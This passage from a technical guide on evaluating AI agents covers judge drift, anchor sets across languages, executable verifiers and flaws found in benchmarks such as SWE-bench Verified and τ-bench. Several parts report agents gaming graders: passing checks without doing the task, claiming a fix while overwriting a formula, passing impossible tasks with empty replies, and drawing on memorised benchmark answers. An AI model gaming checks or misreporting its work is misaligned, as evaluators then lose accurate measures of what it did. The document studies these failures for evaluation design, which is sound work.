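Li's simulations replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives the same scores. Real judges can give different verdicts on the same item across runs, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the share of items affected differed roughly 40-fold between judges. If the usual gap is estimated from a single round of scoring, it will be slightly off and the bets won't be quite fair. Over a long run, even a small error could build up into a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at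 the start reduces this risk.

A more serious gap is that fixed anchors can show that a judge is stable but not that it is accurate on a new agent's outputs, as Jiapeng Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. (*Who Drifted* is by a different Li.) The study compared three judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents on 250 software issues. The judges saw only the issue and the proposed fix, but on the same issues they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half.

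In one case, a new agent configuration solved 0.4 points fewer issues than the old one according to the tests, a difference well within chance. GPT-5 mini scored the new configuration 8.0 points higher, and GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher. An anchor set would not have revealed this discrepancy, because the judges hadn't changed.

Stable results on the anchor set don't justify reusing an old correction for a new agent. When Jiapeng Li corrected each new agent's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase was sampling noise, which the correction magnifies for weak judges like those in the study. Li recommends labelling a random sample of tasks for both versions of the agent at each release, with 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

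A "system" verdict therefore means only that scores fell and the anchors didn't reveal a change in the judge. The agent may have got worse, or it may have started working in a way that the same judge scores lower.

### What separate anchors for each language would cost

Li doesn't name the language of either dataset or compare languages. The anchor monitor pools all topics because Li assumes that a change in the judge probably affects everything. Li acknowledges that pooling makes the monitor slower to detect a change confined to one topic. The same applies to a change confined to one language.

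Some evidence suggests that updating a judge doesn't affect every language equally. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models grade 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school exam and 1,400 English essays by school students. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how far scores moved between versions of a judge, as a percentage of the scoring scale. A minus sign means the newer judge was stricter.

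| Change of judge | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 |

The new Sonnet was much stricter in Portuguese and slightly more lenient in English. The essays and grading criteria also differed between the two languages, so the cause is uncertain. Even among the four sets of English essays, it was stricter on one, more lenient on two, and almost unchanged on the fourth. But checking this update only in English would have missed the 13-point drop in Portuguese.

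Monitoring each language separately means more bets and fewer draws for each bet. Nobody has measured how many extra draws this requires, but the number can be calculated from Li's formulas. Nine languages, five criteria and two directions make 90 bets, so the threshold has to rise from 200 to 1,800 to keep the total false-alarm risk at 5%. Because the money grows by multiplication, the number of draws needed depends on the logarithm of the threshold, and the higher threshold takes about 1.4 times as many draws in the affected language (7.50 / 5.30). Each language gets only a ninth of the draws, and 9 × 1.41 is about 13. Detecting a change in one language therefore takes roughly 13 times as many draws in total as detecting an equally large change with a monitor for a single language.

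The table assumes that the change makes the money grow by 5% for each anchor drawn from an affected language, and that growth is proportional to the square of the average shift, which is roughly true for small shifts.

| Monitor | Threshold | Total draws if every language changes | Total draws if one language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages pooled | 200 | 109 | about 8,800 |
| Each language separately | 1,800 | up to 1,400 | about 1,400 |
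| Both, sharing the 5% risk | 400 pooled, 3,600 separate | 123 | about 1,500 |

Running both kinds of monitor is the best choice here, because together they detect a change almost as fast as the better one in each situation, and they use the same anchor scores. Detecting a change in one language is still slow, because 1,500 draws would take about 7,500 outputs at one draw every five outputs.

Pooling alone can also miss a change in the judge entirely. In the earlier example, an update made the judge more lenient in A and stricter by the same amount in B, so the pooled gap would not move however long the team waited.

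Splitting nine languages by four domains gives 36 cells and takes about 60 times as many draws as a single cell. Few teams could wait that long, so a team might monitor each language continuously and check individual cells only at planned updates.

People would also have to label 1,800 outputs for a set of 200 anchors in each of nine languages, which is 450 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Li increased the number of anchors and the rate of draws together, so the experiments don't show how small an anchor set could be.

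### Leaked and outdated anchors

An anchor set is no longer a fair test if the judge was trained on it. Li's anchors come from public datasets released for training models, so a newer judge's training data may include the outputs and their human scores. That judge could then grade the anchors more accurately than new work.

Zhang and Yang found that two versions of a judge can differ in how familiar they are with the same material. The newer of two Qwen models could identify 29% of the study's research proposals by title, compared with 12% for the older one. The gap between the two versions' scores was somewhat larger on proposals that a judge recognised, though those proposals were older and better on average.

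Sunkavalli checked for leaks by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and testing whether it could reproduce the rest. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection, but a judge can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. It is safer to keep anchors private and use a provider that doesn't train on submitted data.

Anchors also go out of date. People's standards can rise, as the Chatbot Arena votes showed, and last year's outputs may contain few of the mistakes that today's agent makes. A team can replace part of the set at regular intervals, as long as the same judge scores the old and new anchors before the switch. The team must then recalculate the usual gap and restart the bets from one unit. Each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm, so frequent replacement weakens the guarantee.

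Some judges open files or look up data while they grade agent transcripts. If a web page or database has changed since the run, an anchor's score may change even though the judge is the same. The team therefore has to freeze the files and data along with the transcript.

### What to do at a planned update

When a team knows when the judge was updated, it can immediately score the whole anchor set with both versions and compare the two scores for each anchor. It doesn't have to wait for a betting-based test to accumulate evidence.

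In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays, each scored three times by each version, were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, about 2% of the scale, took about 100 essays. A multilingual team would need these numbers of essays in each language.

The team should do this while the old judge is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Stored scores would still allow a comparison on the anchors, but a retired judge can't grade anything new.

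The comparison should cover each cell separately, using the paired test from the section on human-labelled samples. For a pass/fail judge, the team compares sensitivity, specificity and the share of unreadable verdicts. For judges that give scores, Zhang and Yang propose an anchor test of about 200 calls, with three possible problems in order of severity:

| What the anchor scores show | What to do |
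|---|---|
| More than half have the same value, or good and flawed work get nearly the same scores | Don't use the new judge for this work |
| The ranking of outputs has changed more than it does between repeat runs of either version | Rescore old outputs with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Only the general level has moved, and more than 10% of outputs cross the pass mark | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

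Zhang and Yang set these limits by convention, after seeing some of their data, so they are only a starting point. The change measured on the anchors can also be larger or smaller than the change on other work. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the difference was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. Both versions of the judge should therefore also score a random sample of recent outputs from every cell.

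Adjusting the scores takes few human-scored samples and works well for averages. Without adjustment, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge would have made a group of Portuguese essays look 133 points worse on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and any one calibration usually left an error of no more than 13 points.

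Adjusting scores works less well for individual outputs. After the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of proposals, and adjustment reduced this only to 19%. Adjusting every score by the same rule also can't restore the old ranking, because it doesn't change the new judge's order.

If an adjustment isn't good enough, the team can rescore old outputs with the new judge to get one consistent series. This is possible only if the team kept the full transcripts and files. To track average scores over time, it needs to rescore only a random sample from each month and cell.

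If it hasn't kept them, it should start a new series and mark the break on every chart. For one overlapping month, it can publish both judges' scores for the same outputs in each language, so readers can see how much of the jump comes from the judge.

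## How executable verifiers grade, and where language still enters

A team needs anchor sets, corrections and fresh labels because its grader is a language model. For some tasks it can instead use an executable verifier, an ordinary program that a model update can't change. But such a program can reject good work because of a comma or an accent.

### Grading a corrected order

Suppose order 1047 in a spreadsheet lists 12 chairs at €42.50 each, and the customer has written to say that the number should be 21. The agent has to correct the order. A verifier could grade the result in five steps:

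1. Before the run, it saves a copy of the spreadsheet and every other file in the folder.
2. After the run, it opens the spreadsheet and finds the row with order number 1047. This works even if the agent has sorted the rows.
3. It checks that the quantity is the number 21.
4. It recalculates the sheet and checks that the total is €892.50 and still comes from a formula.
5. It compares every other order and every other file with the saved copies.

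The agent passes only if every check succeeds. An agent that typed 892.50 over the formula would fail step 4, and one that also changed order 1046 would fail step 5. Either agent might end by saying it had corrected the order, and a judge that relied on that message would pass it.

Step 5 catches a common mistake, in which the agent makes the required change but also alters a file it should have left alone. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working for a secretary in Bologna who wanted a building case marked as expired in the current register. The agent filled in the required cell correctly, but it had first marked the case as expired in an out-of-date copy.

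WorldBench counts such a run as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of nine agents, met all the task-specific requirements on 59.3% of tasks, but it did so without changing other files on only 49.2%. Across the nine agents, requiring the other files to stay unchanged lowered the pass rate by 10 to 17 points. Those files must stay identical byte for byte, but the benchmark doesn't compare the rest of the target file. An agent could therefore correct order 1047, damage order 1046 in the same sheet and still pass, unless one of the task's own checks covered that row.

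### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones | A repaired function returns the correct invoice total |
| State check | Inspects files, databases or settings after the run | Order 1047 has a quantity of 21 |
| Tool-call check | Compares the agent's actions with those the task required | The agent sent one booking request with the right date |
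| Exact answer | Compares the final answer with a stored one | There are 14 unpaid orders |

A state check needs a reliable way to read the application's state. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides verifiers for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Depending on the program, a verifier queries a browser's debugging interface, reads an application's database, or opens a saved file. Each task has about seven checks on average. One task requires a sales-commission formula, and its verifier checks that the cell contains an IF formula and that the formula gives the right value. A similar check would have caught the missing formulas in the merger spreadsheet that misled a text-only judge.

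State checks accept any sequence of actions that produces the right result, so Wei and colleagues could use the same checks for agents that clicked through menus and for an agent that typed commands. Tool-call checks are stricter and may reject a valid but unexpected sequence. They are useful when an action, such as setting a filter on a search page, leaves no lasting trace.

Unit tests suit code because a program's behaviour matters more than its wording, though they cover only the inputs someone thought to include. Exact answers are the easiest to check, but good work that ends in a small mistake gets no credit.

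### Why an unchanged program does not drift

A deterministic verifier gives the same verdict every time it checks the same files. If the verifier and its environment stay fixed, a change in an agent's score must come from the agent, the choice of tasks or ordinary variation between runs. For tasks that code can check reliably, a team can use the verifier's verdicts in place of human labels in an anchor set.

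A verifier can fail correct work if it doesn't match the installed version of an application. Wei and colleagues asked an agent to import three photos into darktable, a photo-editing program, then tag and rate them. The agent did everything correctly, but the verifier marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in one database file, while the installed version of darktable kept them in another. Teams therefore have to retest the verifier when they update an application, or keep the old version.

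Some environments also contain language models. *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted four agent benchmarks to 23 languages and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to play the user. In DeepPlanning, one of the four, the same model also converts free-form plans into a fixed format before deterministic rules grade them. An update to the model could still change the scores. A team that uses such a benchmark needs to record the versions of these models too.

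### Verifiers and judges compared with people

A stable verifier can still be wrong. Two studies each compared verifiers and judges with human verdicts on 120 agent runs, and got different results.

| | OpenComputer | MiniWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's agreement with people | 94.2% | 88.9% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 79.2% | 92.2% |
| What the verifier inspected | Files and application state | Log of requests to the website |
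| What the judge saw | Reasoning, actions and screenshots | Request log, screenshots and a rubric |

In OpenComputer, the verifier matched people on 113 runs and the judge on 95. The 95% margins of error are about 4 and 7 points, too small to explain the gap. Many of the judge's difficulties came from screenshots. In one example, an agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task required one word in each of two neighbouring cells. The correct and incorrect results look almost the same on screen, but a program that reads the spreadsheet can tell them apart.

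Wei and colleagues made two choices that favoured the verifier. They kept only tasks that code could check, and they repaired the verifiers after comparing their verdicts with a model's on practice tasks. On the same 120 runs, the unrepaired verifiers agreed with people 85.2% of the time, so their lead over the judge would have been about 6 points instead of 15.

MiniWeb, from *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, October 2026), is a collection of 65 artificial websites on which agents search, fill in forms and make purchases. The judge did slightly better than the verifiers there, but if the 120 runs are treated as a simple random sample, the margins of error are about 5 and 6 points and the intervals overlap. Two people who labelled runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86, close to the judge's 0.84 and not far above the verifiers' 0.77.

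Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The MiniWeb judge could read the request log, which showed what the agent had sent to the site, while the OpenComputer judge had to infer the state of a file from pictures of it. The tasks also differed. MiniWeb includes steps where the agent has to interpret what it reads, and these are harder to check by matching a pattern in a log.

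The two MiniWeb graders can also make the same mistake. They agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 runs. Together with the audit's error rates of 7.8% for the judge and 11.1% for the verifiers, this implies that both were wrong on roughly 6% of runs. A team that had people review only the runs where the graders disagreed would miss those errors.

The graders did better on artificial cases. Pham-Dinh and colleagues first tested them on 183 successful human demonstrations, the same demonstrations cut off before the last required step, and 183 empty runs. Both graders were right more than 98% of the time. Real agents fail in less obvious ways, so a high score on cases like these doesn't show how well a grader will judge real runs.

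### Numbers, dates, characters and names

The examples in both studies are in English. In other languages, a verifier encounters formatting differences that may have little to do with whether the agent did its job.

One French task in WorldBench asks the agent to work out a mileage payment and email the amount to a treasurer. The payment is €42.56 (112 km at €0.38 per km), and the verifier searches the email for "42,56" because French uses a decimal comma. An agent that wrote "42.56" would fail even though its arithmetic was right.

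Whether that is fair depends on what the test is for. If the agent has to write a proper French business email, using the decimal comma correctly is part of the task. If only the amount matters, the program should convert both versions to numbers before comparing them. The conversion also has to follow the right convention, since a program that treats every comma as a thousands separator would turn 42,56 into 4,256.

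A state check can often avoid the problem. A spreadsheet stores 42.56 as the same number whether it displays a comma or a point. The order verifier would therefore also work in French, as long as the agent entered the value as a number and not as text.

Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed runs and found that agents had used the wrong local conventions in 6.8% of the English failures and 21.4% of the non-English ones, rising to 26.9% in Chinese. If the first two shares applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, these mistakes would account for about 9 of the 11 points between its English and non-English results. Much of the apparent language gap might then come from formatting. Ranaldi and colleagues don't report how many of these mistakes would have mattered to the user.

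Other details can cause similar trouble:

| Detail | Example | A safer check |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 03/04/2026 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Italy; 2026 is 2569 in the Thai calendar | Convert every date to one standard form |
| Digits | A Farsi document may show 21 as ۲۱ | Convert digits before comparing numbers |
| Accents | A computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" plus a separate accent | Convert both texts to the same Unicode form |
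| File encoding | A program that expects modern Unicode text may garble an older Japanese file | Detect or specify the encoding |
| Names | The Korean surname 이 may appear as Lee, Yi or Rhee | Match a customer number, or list the accepted spellings |
| Word endings | The Polish city Kraków becomes "Krakowie" in the phrase for "in Kraków" | Accept every correct form |

Word endings are a particular problem for verifiers that search free text for a fixed string. Kuang and colleagues warn that an output parser written for English may fail when another language changes the form or order of words. In the Bologna task, for example, the verifier checks for "Scaduta", the feminine form of "expired", because the Italian word for "case" is feminine. An agent that wrote the masculine "Scaduto" would fail the whole task because of a grammatical slip.

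### When translation breaks the link between task and tool

Verifiers also rely on the task, the tools and the stored data using the same names. If a Hindi task asks the agent to message अनिल but the contact list still has "Anil", a tool that compares the two as strings won't find a match.

The government agent exercise had mismatches like this. Its teams translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. They kept programming keywords in English and translated tool names only where programmers in that language would normally do so. Seah and colleagues report that a name or parameter sometimes changed in a task but stayed the same in the tool, or changed in one language but not in another. Some tools then failed. People reviewed the translations but couldn't fully test every function.

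Even in English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons, so translation wasn't the only cause of failure. When a broken tool had spoiled a run, the human annotators could mark it as impossible to assess. A simple pass/fail verifier would record such a run as a failure, making the language look harder for the agent than it was.

Kuang and colleagues built a procedure to prevent these mismatches. A coding agent first runs the original benchmark and traces where the software uses each piece of text. It then sorts the text into three groups:

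- Text that must stay identical, such as tool names, order numbers and the codes that the grader looks for.
- Ordinary prose, such as instructions, which a model translates in context.
- Shared names, such as cities, products and weekdays, which a model translates once and reuses everywhere.

Three checking agents, one of which uses the same model as the coding agent, then run the original and translated versions side by side, and people review the problems the agents report. In a test on 40 tasks adapted into Chinese, translating each piece of text separately left broken references in eight tasks. Reusing the translations of shared names reduced that number to three. The full procedure reduced it to one, but used 3.35 times as many tokens as separate translation. The test covered only Chinese, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work for Lao or Telugu.

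A tool can work less well in some languages even when the translation is consistent. The shopping tasks in DeepPlanning use a search tool that matches words in the query to words in the product listing. Across five agents, 6% to 17% of searches returned nothing in English, compared with 54% to 69% in low-resource languages. On one task, Qwen 3.8 Max found the same four products with five searches in English and 158 in Telugu. The agent's choice of words caused some of this difference, since it began by searching the Telugu catalogue in English. A verifier that checks only the final shopping cart would grade the two runs the same.

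### How three multilingual benchmarks divide the grading

| | PolyWorkBench | WorldBench | BabelArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 67 | 1,600 | 699, each in every language |
| Languages | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Source of the tasks | New tasks, many of which mix languages | New tasks for each language and country | Translations of four existing benchmarks |
| Role of code | Produces the main score | Makes about 89% of the checks | Grades DeepPlanning |
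| Role of the judge | Gives a separate quality score | Makes about 11% of the checks | Helps grade the other three benchmarks |
| Role of people | A second author checks each task | Local annotators check tasks, and people label 400 judged items | Reviewers check the adaptation, and experts rate translations in seven languages |

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains office tasks in which the agent may get instructions in Korean, log files in Chinese and a manual in English. The main score, Grade, comes from weighted checks on the finished files, such as whether a tax calculation uses the right rates. A second score, Pytest, is the share of automated tests that the files pass. A judge also rates qualities such as the accuracy of the language.

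Grade correlated at 0.88 with Pytest and only 0.23 with the judge. The high correlation with Pytest is weak evidence that Grade is right, because both scores come from programs that check the same files for much the same things. The judge often gave a score of exactly zero, and it gave outputs with a perfect Grade an average of only 0.59. Li and colleagues report no human verdicts on the agents' outputs, so the low correlation doesn't show which grader was wrong. The paper also names GPT-5.4 as the judge in one place and Claude Opus 4.7 in another, which makes the judge's scores hard to reproduce.

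The table shows the average Grade of the two best systems, by the main language of the instructions. It leaves out Arabic, which has only one task, and tasks with no main language.

| Language | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GLM-5.2 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 13 | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| English | 10 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| Russian | 7 | 0.827 | 0.961 |
| Chinese | 6 | 0.972 | 0.959 |
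| French | 6 | 0.973 | 0.693 |
| Japanese | 6 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 0.957 | 0.865 |
| Spanish | 4 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| German | 3 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

Claude scored highest in French and lowest in Russian, while GLM scored highest in Russian and lowest in French. With so few tasks, one failure can decide a language's average. One Russian task asks for a marketplace listing, and 24 of 30 systems scored below 0.4 on it, averaging 0.04. Compared with a full score, a score near zero on one of the seven Russian tasks lowers the average by about 0.14. The tasks also differ between languages, so these figures are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

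WorldBench has 200 tasks for each of eight settings, counting American and British English separately. Its programs check for required or forbidden text, spreadsheet values, new files and clashing calendar entries. A judge grades emails and notes, but only after a program confirms that they contain the required keywords. A task may have several checks and passes only if all succeed, so the judge may affect more than 11% of the tasks.

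On 400 human-labelled items, three judges agreed with the human labels with kappas of 0.76 to 0.81, and their majority verdict reached 0.84. The majority verdict passed about two percentage points more of the emails and notes than people did. Ranaldi and colleagues don't give these figures by language, so a judge that was too lenient in Chinese could go unnoticed.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents completed without changing other files.

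| Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | 58.4 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| English (UK) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| Italian | 49.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| French | 47.7 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| Portuguese | 46.9 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| German | 46.2 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Chinese | 38.6 | 38.8 | 43.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of the languages from Spanish to German could be due to chance. Gemini's 20-point drop from American English to Chinese is too large to be chance. The smallest Qwen model scored 13.8% in both, so Chinese wasn't harder for every agent. The researchers wrote different tasks for each setting, matched for topic, application and length, and they warn against attributing the gaps to language alone.

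BabelArena comes closer to isolating the effect of language because every task appears in all 23 languages. Its results group the languages into three levels, from high-resource to low-resource, by how much training data is available for them. All five agents did worse in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one, by 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 45.9% to 36.4%.

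Some of that drop could come from the translations or the judge. Human experts rated the translations only in the seven high-resource languages, where the agreement between them was a kappa of 0.71. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the translations in the other sixteen. The same model helped check the translated benchmarks and then judged agents on three of them. If it misread Khmer, for example, it might do so in all three roles. Kuang and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts on agents with human labels in any language.

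In all three projects, people mainly checked the tasks. Only WorldBench reports a human-labelled sample of agents' outputs, and that sample covers only the checks a judge performs. None of the projects shows how often its programs wrongly pass or fail an agent in each language.

### What code cannot settle

A program can check that a Bengali email to a tenant states the correct deposit and deadline, but not whether the email is polite, the Bengali is natural or the legal advice is sound. Someone could write rules that partly cover these qualities, such as a list of rude words, but an email can be insulting without using any of them.

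Layout can also be hard for programs to check. While creating tasks for OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues found 17 with at least one requirement that their programs couldn't verify. For example, a program can find the boxes and arrows in a diagram but may not be able to tell whether an arrow appears to connect the right two boxes. The team left these tasks out of the benchmark, which keeps the scores reproducible but means the benchmark doesn't measure that kind of work.

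A verifier can also pass an agent that writes to the user in the wrong language. BabelArena uses a separate judge to check whether everything the agent writes for the user is in the task's language. On DeepPlanning, Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest success rate, 46.0%, but used the right language throughout in only 75.8% of runs. Across the agents, most lapses were switches to English, often in a short phrase such as "Let me compile a travel plan now". The rules that grade the plan don't check for this, although some users would find it annoying or confusing.

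Teams can limit what the judge grades by splitting the criteria. In the tenant's case, code would check the amount, the date and the recipient, while a judge would assess tone and advice. The team would then need human labels mainly for tone and advice.

### Gathering evidence before a verdict

Writing a verifier for every task is expensive, and some requests arrive only once. A model can write and run the checks itself after seeing the task. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that does this in stages:

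1. One model turns the agent's run into a list of claims.
2. Another works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't talk it into an easier goal.
3. A critic looks for results that would pass the proposed checks but fail the task, or the reverse.
4. For each check, one model proposes a method, a second carries it out and a third reviews the evidence.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict.

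If a check can't run, the system reports the requirement as unverified. It can reject a run only on conclusive evidence. Despite its name, the system still relies on language models to decide what to check and whether the evidence is good enough, so it is closer to Gandalf, the judge that inspects bankers' files, than to an executable verifier.

Sun and colleagues tested it on five recorded runs of each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The aim was to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's own tests. On 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because all five runs had passed or all five had failed. The last column of the table covers the other 36.

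| Method | Model | Tasks out of 89 | Tasks out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Scoring transcripts | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Scoring transcripts, stronger version | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |

With the same model, running checks led to six more solved tasks than reading transcripts. The lead over the strongest transcript method was only about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The scoring also counted a task as solved if any run tied for first place had passed, which may inflate the score of a method that produces ties.

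Of the six misses, two occurred because the system accepted a failed run using the agent's own output as proof, two because it rejected the only good run by reading an instruction too literally, and two because it couldn't carry out the decisive checks. Checking a run took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three.

The system can also report problems to an agent while the agent works. With these reports, the same agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. Each result comes from one run per task. Runs with the reports took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing time.

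Executable evidence doesn't stop this kind of grader from drifting. Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on several tasks where they knew Luna had made mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document in a collection. Luna verified a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's ranking, while Terra gave only a partial verdict. On a correct run of the same task, Luna rejected the answer because no output showed the software's version number, and Terra accepted other evidence of the version.

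Terra was right both times, but a different update could just as well introduce errors. The system saves its checks and their results, so a team could rerun the old checks after an update. If the results matched but the verdict had changed, the new model must have chosen different checks or interpreted the evidence differently.

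## When the verifier is wrong, and how verifiers are checked

An executable verifier always gives the same files the same verdict, so it will repeat any mistake it makes on them. A team therefore needs to know how often its verifiers are wrong, as it does with a judge.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a valid solution that its programmer didn't foresee. One task in SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The task description doesn't say what to call any new function, but the tests start by importing one:

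```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

If the agent solves the problem with a function that has a different name, this line crashes and the solution fails before any test checks the function's behavior.

A verifier can also accept an invalid solution. In another task, the agent has to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to a second program, which accepts only text. The original test was essentially this:

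```
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

The test uses a password that is already text, so a patch passes even if it doesn't convert numeric passwords to text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that had passed despite this mistake. Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task.

False rejections lower a verifier's sensitivity and false acceptances lower its specificity, so they distort scores in the same way as a judge's errors. Finding them requires checking the failed runs for false rejections and the passed runs for false acceptances.

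### Bad tasks and bad verdicts

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions that a benchmark should meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Both coding examples above violate outcome validity.

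The airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, lack task validity because an agent can pass some of them without knowing the airline's rules. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that gave only empty replies passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

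They turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The team measured the effect of some flaws:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty replies pass the impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
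| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Automatically generated test inputs cover too few cases | Overstates correct solutions by 31 points |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Faulty text matching | Overstates performance by 5.2% |
| CVE-Bench (security tasks) | Several, which the checklist helped to fix | Fixing them removed 33 points of overstatement |

The checklist tells developers to freeze the environment, clear leftovers from the previous task, and prove each task can be done by writing a program that solves it. Verifiers that match text should accept different wordings of the right answer and detect when a word such as "not" reverses its meaning. A multilingual team has to redo both text-matching items for each language. Turkish, for example, usually negates a verb with a suffix, so a search for a separate word would miss the negation.

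### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is probably the best-known human-verified task set, and its history shows how much careful reviewers can miss. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took bugs from 12 open-source Python projects and graded agents with the projects' own tests. Developers had written those tests to check one particular fix, so other valid fixes could fail.

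OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people independently rated whether each task's description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A single serious objection removed a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from choosing easier tasks.

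The developers rated every task on whether its tests would reject correct solutions, but an optional comment was the only place to report tests that were too easy to pass. Later audits found many such tests. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches that had passed, and correcting their results changed 11 of 45 positions on the leaderboard.

Yu and colleagues searched more thoroughly for the same error by having language models write extra tests for the code affected by each fix. The models then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues loosened any new tests that depended on details of the official fix, but some may still be too strict, so 19.8%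 may be an overestimate.

OpenAI later found that the 2024 screening had missed many false rejections. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

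Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, since a model is more likely to fail a task with unfair tests. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, while OpenAI examined tasks that its model often failed, so neither audit gives an agent's true success rate.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. This makes unfair tests worse, because a model that has memorized the official fix can meet a requirement the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

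In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

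Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. Leading models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 8% of the benchmark's tasks were broken but still passed. Some had tests that checked too little, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

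### Scores before and after a repair

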